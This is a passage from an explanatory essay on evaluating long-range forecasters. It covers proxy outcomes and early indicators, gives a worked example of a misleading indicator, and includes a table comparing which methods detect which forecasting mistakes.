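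A good substitute can be better than the outcome for comparing forecasters, because it contains less random noise. In a simulation, Holzmann and Klar compared four models' forecasts of how much a price would vary from day to day. When they scored 1,000 forecasts against daily price changes, the best model's advantage over the others gave test statistics of 0.8 to 1.0, too small to distinguish from chance. With price changes measured every five minutes, the statistics rose to 3.5 to 4.0, which is clear evidence of an advantage. But those substitutes are available on the same day as the outcome, so the relationship between the two has no time to change.

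Now suppose government subsidies for pilot plants have weakened the link between having a plant and succeeding, so that only 20% of the technologies with one will succeed. Two forecasters know that a certain plant will open. One forecasts a 55% chance that its technology will succeed, and the other forecasts 25%.

| | Forecast of 55% | Forecast of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error against the old link (60%) | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |
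| Squared error against the true chance (20%) | 0.1225 | 0.0025 |

The indicator ranks the worse forecaster first. By the formula, this happens whenever the true chance and the substitute are on opposite sides of the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is 40% here. If the true chance had fallen only to 45%, the ranking would have been correct, but the indicator would still have misled anyone who used it to check calibration, because 60% would have looked like the right probability. An imperfect indicator can therefore be good enough to choose between forecasters but not to test their probabilities.

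The indicators that respond fastest may also be the least reliable. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, examined 70 early measures in more than 300 experiments on a large online recommendation system. The measures that responded most readily to a change in the product tended to correlate less strongly with its long-term effect. By combining several measures, they found indicators that were eight times as sensitive as the main long-term measure and consistently moved in the same direction as it. They needed hundreds of completed experiments to learn how the early measures related to the long-term one. Forecasters have far fewer past cases for learning how a pilot plant or a new AI benchmark result relates to events five years later.

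### What each method can detect

The methods differ most in how they treat mistakes that many forecasters share. The table assumes five-year questions and a forecaster who makes only the mistake named in each row.

| Mistake | Consistency checks | Revision tests | Recursive forecasting | Others' forecasts | Early indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related probabilities contradict each other | Detect it at once | Usually miss it | Usually misses it | Usually miss it | Usually miss it |
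| Overreacting to news | Miss it | Detect it within months | Detects it within months | Detect it if others react correctly | Detect it if the link holds |
| A wrong yearly rate that everyone believes | Miss it | Detect drift after a year or so | Detects it as questions resolve | Miss it | Detect it if the link holds |
| Failing to expect a change in the fourth year | Miss it | Miss it until the change begins | Misses it until the change begins | Miss it if others share it | Detect it only if the indicator anticipates the change |

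Using several methods together makes it harder for a bad forecaster to pass. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the revision tests but fails the conditional consistency rules. Forecasters who share a belief in the wrong yearly rate would do well under reciprocal scoring, but the drift in their forecasts would eventually reveal the error. A forecaster who is coherent, updates sensibly and agrees with other experts could still pass every test for three years and miss a change that begins in the fourth.
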